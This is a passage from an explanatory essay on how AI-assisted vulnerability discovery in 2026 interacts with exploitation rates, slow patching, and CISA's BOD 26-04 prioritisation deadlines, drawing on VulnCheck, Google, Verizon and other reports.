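AI might also increase the number of flaws that attackers exploit. The number available to them has certainly grown. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reported in mid-November that more than 100,000 new CVEs had already been recorded that year, over twice the 2025 total. VulnCheck says that researchers found most of them with AI's help. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck counted 100,222, while the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Some of the long-run growth is because the CVE Program now lets more organisations issue identifiers.

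VulnCheck also says that the share of flaws that are exploited has held steady at about 1.4 percent. At that rate, a doubled total means about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 670.

However, the share fell from 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Newly exploited flaws rose by 10 percent from the previous six months, while CVEs rose by 45 percent. VulnCheck calculates the share by dividing the number of flaws newly listed as exploited by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Many of the exploited flaws are years old, so the share is not the chance that a new flaw will be exploited.

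Counts from later in the year are harder to reconcile. Cornelißen gives 1,363 exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue for 2026 by mid-November. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines VulnCheck's catalogue with three others, had 674 after eight months. If both are right and count the same thing, the catalogues added about as many exploited flaws in ten weeks as in the first eight months. The gap could reflect a real surge, a batch of old cases or a difference in counting, and the 1,363 is weak evidence until someone explains it.

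Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, found a clearer increase and concluded that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, against 127 in the whole of 2025. Its totals are much smaller than VulnCheck's because they include only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period.

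In the subheading of *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, Woollacott (2026) puts the rise in exploitation at almost 100 percent. The article's figures show a rise of 71 percent, from an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. CISA's catalogue shows a smaller rise. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, against 224 in 2025.

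| Count | Earlier period | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs published (Cornelißen, from CVE.ICU) | 48,150 in 2025 | 97,664 by 14 November | +103% |
| Exploited flaws a month, Google (Woollacott) | 10.5 in 2025 | 18, January to August | +71% |
| Additions to CISA's catalogue (KBY Technologies) | 224 in 2025 | 324 by 27 November | +45% |
| Newly exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | About 450, second half of 2025 | 495, first half of 2026 | +10% |

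On each of these measures, exploitation grew more slowly than disclosure. The lists overlap only partly. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 flaws on its list in its honeypots, but CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

Attackers don't yet seem to favour the flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, and saw evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3 percent), about the same as the overall rate. That may change, because exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure and many of these flaws are recent. AI-found flaws are also attractive targets, since half of them let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, according to a Google analysis reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

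According to Google, zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month between January and August 2026. There were 22 in August alone, according to Otto, though one month may be a blip. If Google's monthly totals of 10.5 and 18 include those zero-days, then n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7 and account for more than half of the increase in the total. Victims of n-day attacks already had a patch available. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and published exploits than to look for new flaws.

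## Why are fixes installed slowly, and does that make faster discovery help attackers?

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is the broadest study of how slowly organisations install patches and how often attackers get in through software flaws. Verizon, a telecoms company, pools cases every year from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurance brokers and firms that investigate break-ins. This edition covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025 and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, meaning cases where data reached someone unauthorised.

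Verizon counted 19,905 breaches that didn't come from mistakes or insider misuse. Attackers first got in through a software flaw in 31 percent of them, up from 20 percent a year earlier, which made flaws the most common way in for the first time. Stolen credentials, previously the most common, fell to 13 percent, partly because Verizon now counts pretexting (getting access by telling a made-up story) separately, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026). The 31 percent includes zero-days, which owners couldn't have patched in time.

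Verizon's patching figures come from separate data on about 13,000 organisations. The security firm Qualys contributed more than a billion patching records, which *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes in more detail. Qualys counts "instances", so one flaw on a thousand machines is a thousand instances.

| Flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue | Year before | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Share that organisations fully fixed (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
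| Median time to a full fix (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |
| Instances (Abbasi) | 296 million | 527 million |
| Instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw (Abbasi) | 27% | 35% |

The median organisation also had about 50 percent more of these flaws to fix, so organisations appear to have done roughly as much patching as before. For every 100 flaws a year earlier, they fixed 38. Now they have 150 and fix 26 percent, or 39. This arithmetic is rough because it mixes a median with an overall share, but Abbasi also finds that organisations kept up their effort. They closed more instances than in any earlier year, and the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at 9 days.

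The 43-day figure is probably longer than the 9-day one because it runs until an organisation has fixed a flaw on all its machines. The typical lag may be even longer, since organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws and a median that included the rest would presumably exceed 43 days.

Verizon's data ends before the release of the strongest 2026 models, and its statements about AI are not entirely consistent. In its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon says AI has cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours, but gives no measurement of this. The report itself is more restrained, finding that attackers who used AI to develop malware mostly reproduced well-known techniques. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware samples it observed used techniques with at most one known example.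 Verizon blames the slower patching on the growing number of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

### Why owners wait

Installing a patch on one laptop takes a few minutes. Because updates sometimes break things, a company with thousands of servers usually tries the patch on a test system, gets someone to approve the change, and then waits for a maintenance window when the service can go down.

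The best-known example of an update causing widespread failures is from July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The update reached customers' machines automatically and all at once. Although it contained new data for detecting attacks rather than a patch for a flaw, administrators who spent that weekend restarting computers by hand have good reason to wait until others have installed the next update.

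Owners also can't patch software they don't know they have. Many products contain open-source components that the buyer never chose and may not be able to see. PHP, for instance, runs about 70 percent of the websites whose server-side language is known. In OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), Jeff Borek and Mike Linksvayer point out that the project can release a fix but generally doesn't control the systems that run PHP. Distributors and product makers must include the fix in what they supply, and operators must then deploy it.

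The number of patches has grown too. Krebs on Security reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. Each owner has fewer than 1,400 separate updates to install, because Microsoft bundles many fixes into one cumulative update and nobody runs all of its products. But a larger update changes more code, so owners have more to test, and an owner who rejects it because of one bad change also misses all the other fixes.

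Some systems never get a patch. A legacy system is one still in use although its software is old, hard to update or no longer supported by its maker. If the maker has gone out of business, *D* in the exposure model lasts until the owner replaces the system or cuts it off from attackers.

### From browsers to power plants

Fixes are installed fastest where one company controls the machines. A webmail provider can patch its own servers without involving its users. Browsers that update themselves come close to this. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Web Browser Security* (2009), Frei and Duebendorfer used Google's server logs to check which versions people were running. Three weeks after a release, 97 percent of active Chrome users had the new version, compared with 24 percent for Opera, which at the time left much more of the updating to the user. The figures are old, but few studies since have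 compared silent and manual updating so directly.

Much of the data behind Verizon's 43-day figure comes from company servers and office machines. Network edge devices, such as firewalls and the gateways that let staff connect from home, are more exposed because they must be reachable from the internet, and restarting one can disconnect a whole office. The 2025 edition of Verizon's report found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the edge device flaws it tracked.

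Hospitals take much longer to patch their equipment, with an average of 491 days according to the US health research agency ARPA-H. A hospital has to find a time when the machine is free, and it often needs the manufacturer to approve or install the update. Operators of industrial control systems, which run machinery in factories and power plants, may have to wait for a planned shutdown, which can be a year or more after the last one. Their equipment also tends to stay in service for decades, so a lot of it is legacy equipment.

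These figures come from different methods and shouldn't be compared too closely. But the gap between three weeks and 491 days is too large for the difference in methods to explain, and attackers can look for the owners who are slow to install fixes. In the PaperCut campaign, GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations, half of them schools. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that the first 11 were compromised within 26 seconds of the campaign's launch.

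### The case that discovery helps attackers

Security researchers were arguing about this long before AI could find flaws. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla compared the harm from flaws that defenders find and publish with the harm from flaws they leave alone, and found no clear evidence that searching for flaws made software better. The argument is roughly that a flaw does no harm while no attacker knows about it, even if it has been in a program for ten years. Once a researcher reports the flaw and the maker publishes a patch, attackers can work out the flaw from the patch and attack machines that haven't installed it, which puts those machines at greater risk than before.

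AI makes slow patching more dangerous by producing more patches for attackers to read and by making them easier to turn into exploits. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, writes that attackers with AI find it "cheaper to turn a patch diff or advisory into a working exploit". Ezra and Zhang, who quote him in an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, think a shortage of working exploits was what held attackers back. If so, slow patching used to be less dangerous than it looked, because attackers never tried to exploit most unpatched flaws.

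Discovering more flaws can also do harm when attackers ignore them, because they still take up the time of the people who install patches. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares the situation to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output, because reports of flaws multiply while the capacity to fix them stays flat. Abbasi makes the same point, and Verizon's figures fit it, since organisations fixed a smaller share of their flaws once they had more. But attackers had already exploited those flaws, so the figures don't show how much delay comes from patches for flaws that nobody was using.

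The conclusion that faster discovery helps attackers overall depends on assuming that attackers wouldn't have found most of these flaws soon anyway, that they have the time and motive to use many of the new patches to develop attacks, and that owners won't start installing fixes much faster. The second assumption looks weaker in practice than in theory, because the number of exploited flaws has grown more slowly than the number of disclosed flaws in 2026.

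### Would attackers have found the flaws anyway?

The usual reply to the concern that faster discovery helps attackers is that attackers have AI too, so a flaw that a defender's model can find won't stay hidden for long. How likely attackers must be to find the flaw themselves for this reply to hold depends on how quickly owners patch.

Consider only flaws that attackers would exploit once a patch revealed them, and reuse the invented numbers from the exposure model. For an owner who takes 40 days to patch, publishing the fix creates 39.5 days of exposure. Leaving the flaw alone creates 70 days if attackers find it themselves, and none if they don't. If *p* is the chance that they do, publishing is better for this owner when

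70*p* > 39.5, or *p* > 56 percent.

For an owner who patches in 2 days, publishing creates 1.5 days of exposure and a zero-day creates 32 days, so the threshold drops to about 5 percent. The same discovery can therefore help owners who patch promptly and harm those who don't.

The best-known estimate of *p* from before AI is low. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that outsiders publicly discovered about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws per year. At that rate, the prompt owner comes out ahead within a year, but the slow owner takes about 14 years. If AI made rediscovery ten times as common, the slow owner would also come out ahead in about a year.

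Nobody has published a good estimate of the rate with current models. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger can't be used to estimate it, because many of Anthropic's reports repeated its own findings. The PaperCut attackers used a cheap model whose weights anyone can download, so ordinary criminals can clearly get capable tools. However, the attackers used the model on flaws that were already public.

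Counting days also leaves out how many people get attacked. Spies often save a zero-day for a few valuable targets because each use risks revealing it, while criminals can use a published flaw against everyone who hasn't patched. This raises the threshold for a school or small business, but may lower it for a ministry or defense contractor, which could be one of those few targets.

### Can the flaws run out?

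Another reply is that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so finding them faster brings forward the day when few are left. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take security unusually seriously. They traced reported flaws to the version that introduced them, and found that researchers reported fewer and fewer flaws from the first version studied over seven and a half years. But the median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years.

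AI could shorten that a good deal for old code. But it also writes a lot of new code, and the supply of flaws won't shrink if developers add them as fast as others remove them. This reply therefore depends on software makers checking new code before they release it. Those checks would help more than patching does, because a flaw that never ships needs no patch, and attackers then have no patched version to compare with the unpatched one.

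Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, argued in April 2026 that the danger is transitional, and that defenders will end up with better software once AI has cleared the accumulated flaws. This is plausible for browsers and cloud services, which get each fix within days or weeks. It is much less convincing for a hospital that takes 491 days, and it fails for a legacy system whose supplier no longer exists. Every flaw that AI finds in that system's old code stays open, so the danger lasts until somebody replaces or isolates the system.

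### Shortening the lag

Automatic updating has the clearest measured benefit, as the Chrome figures show. Extending it to company servers risks another outage like the one CrowdStrike caused. Suppliers can limit the damage by sending an update to a small group of machines first and stopping if they crash. But each stage takes time, and watching the first group for a day would take longer than the half day the hypothetical attacker needed to build an exploit.

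AI might help by testing updates against each owner's own setup and managing the rollout. Abbasi argues that only "autonomous remediation", in which software finds and fixes exposed machines without waiting for people, can close the gap. Qualys sells tools for this, and Abbasi gives no figures showing that customers who use them are attacked less. His survival curves also show that owners patched faster in 2023 and again in 2024 before slowing in 2025, which weakens the claim that ordinary methods have reached their limit.

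Verizon suggests that patching may have a maximum speed, or "speed of light". In a passage that the security firm runZero quotes, it says organisations at their best fix only 30 to 40 percent of instances of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) within a week of detection, so "choosing the correct ones to patch really is the key strategy".

CISA's new directive for US federal agencies takes this approach. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, gives as one of its reasons that AI may narrow the time between a patch's release and its exploitation. Agencies have to ask whether attackers have already exploited the flaw, whether the affected system faces the public internet, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether it would give total control or only partial control. The CERT Coordination Center sets out all 16 combinations in *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE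 SSVC DECISION TREE*, and they reduce to these rules:

| Flaw | Conditions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| In the KEV catalogue | At least two of: public system, automatable, total control | 3 days |
| In the KEV catalogue | One or none of those | 14 days |
| Not in the catalogue | All three | 3 days |
| Not in the catalogue | Public system, and either automatable or total control | 14 days |
| Not in the catalogue | Public system only, or automatable on a non-public system | 60 days |
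| Not in the catalogue | Neither public nor automatable | Next major upgrade |

For KEV flaws that give total control, the three-day deadline comes with a check for signs that attackers have already broken in.

The bottom row matters as much as the top one because deferring those fixes frees up time. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA found that only 1 percent of the flaws at one large agency needed fixing in three days, while 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

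Agencies also need to know which row a flaw belongs in. According to the directive, CISA publishes its ratings for every CVE. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found them for only 45.8 percent, so agencies would have to assess the rest themselves. VulnCheck has an interest in pointing out this gap because it sells ratings that fill it.

The directive has no measured results yet. Agencies must start meeting its deadlines by 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that certifies cloud services. The PHP flaws of October show that even a quick order can come well after an attack begins. The PHP project released its patches on 21 October, and Ezra and Zhang report that exploit attempts reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours earlier. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address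 exploited PHP flaws* that CISA gave agencies until 29 October to act. An agency that took all the time allowed would have been open to attack for more than eight days.

### Protecting systems that stay unpatched

Owners who can't patch in time can make a flaw harder to reach by taking the machine off the public internet, letting it connect only to the few systems it needs, or filtering out traffic that looks like a known exploit. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that Dick O'Brien of the security firm Symantec wants organisations to "assume exploit", or plan as if attackers can already use some flaw in their systems. This advice is sensible for a hospital with a ten-year-old scanner, and it also works against some zero-days.

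Under BOD 26-04, moving a system off the public internet extends the deadline for fixing some flaws from 3 days to 60. This applies to automatable flaws outside the KEV catalogue that give attackers total control. But if attackers have already exploited the flaw, the deadline stays at 3 days, because an intruder who gets in through another machine could still reach the system. In some cases, FedRAMP similarly lets cloud providers block the route to a flaw instead of fully fixing it.

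There is less evidence that shielding reduces break-ins than that automatic updates spread patches quickly. Filters also need upkeep, because an attacker can often alter an exploit to get past a rule written for the first version. Isolation is harder to get around, but a medical scanner still has to send its images to the doctors who read them, and an attacker might use any connection it needs.
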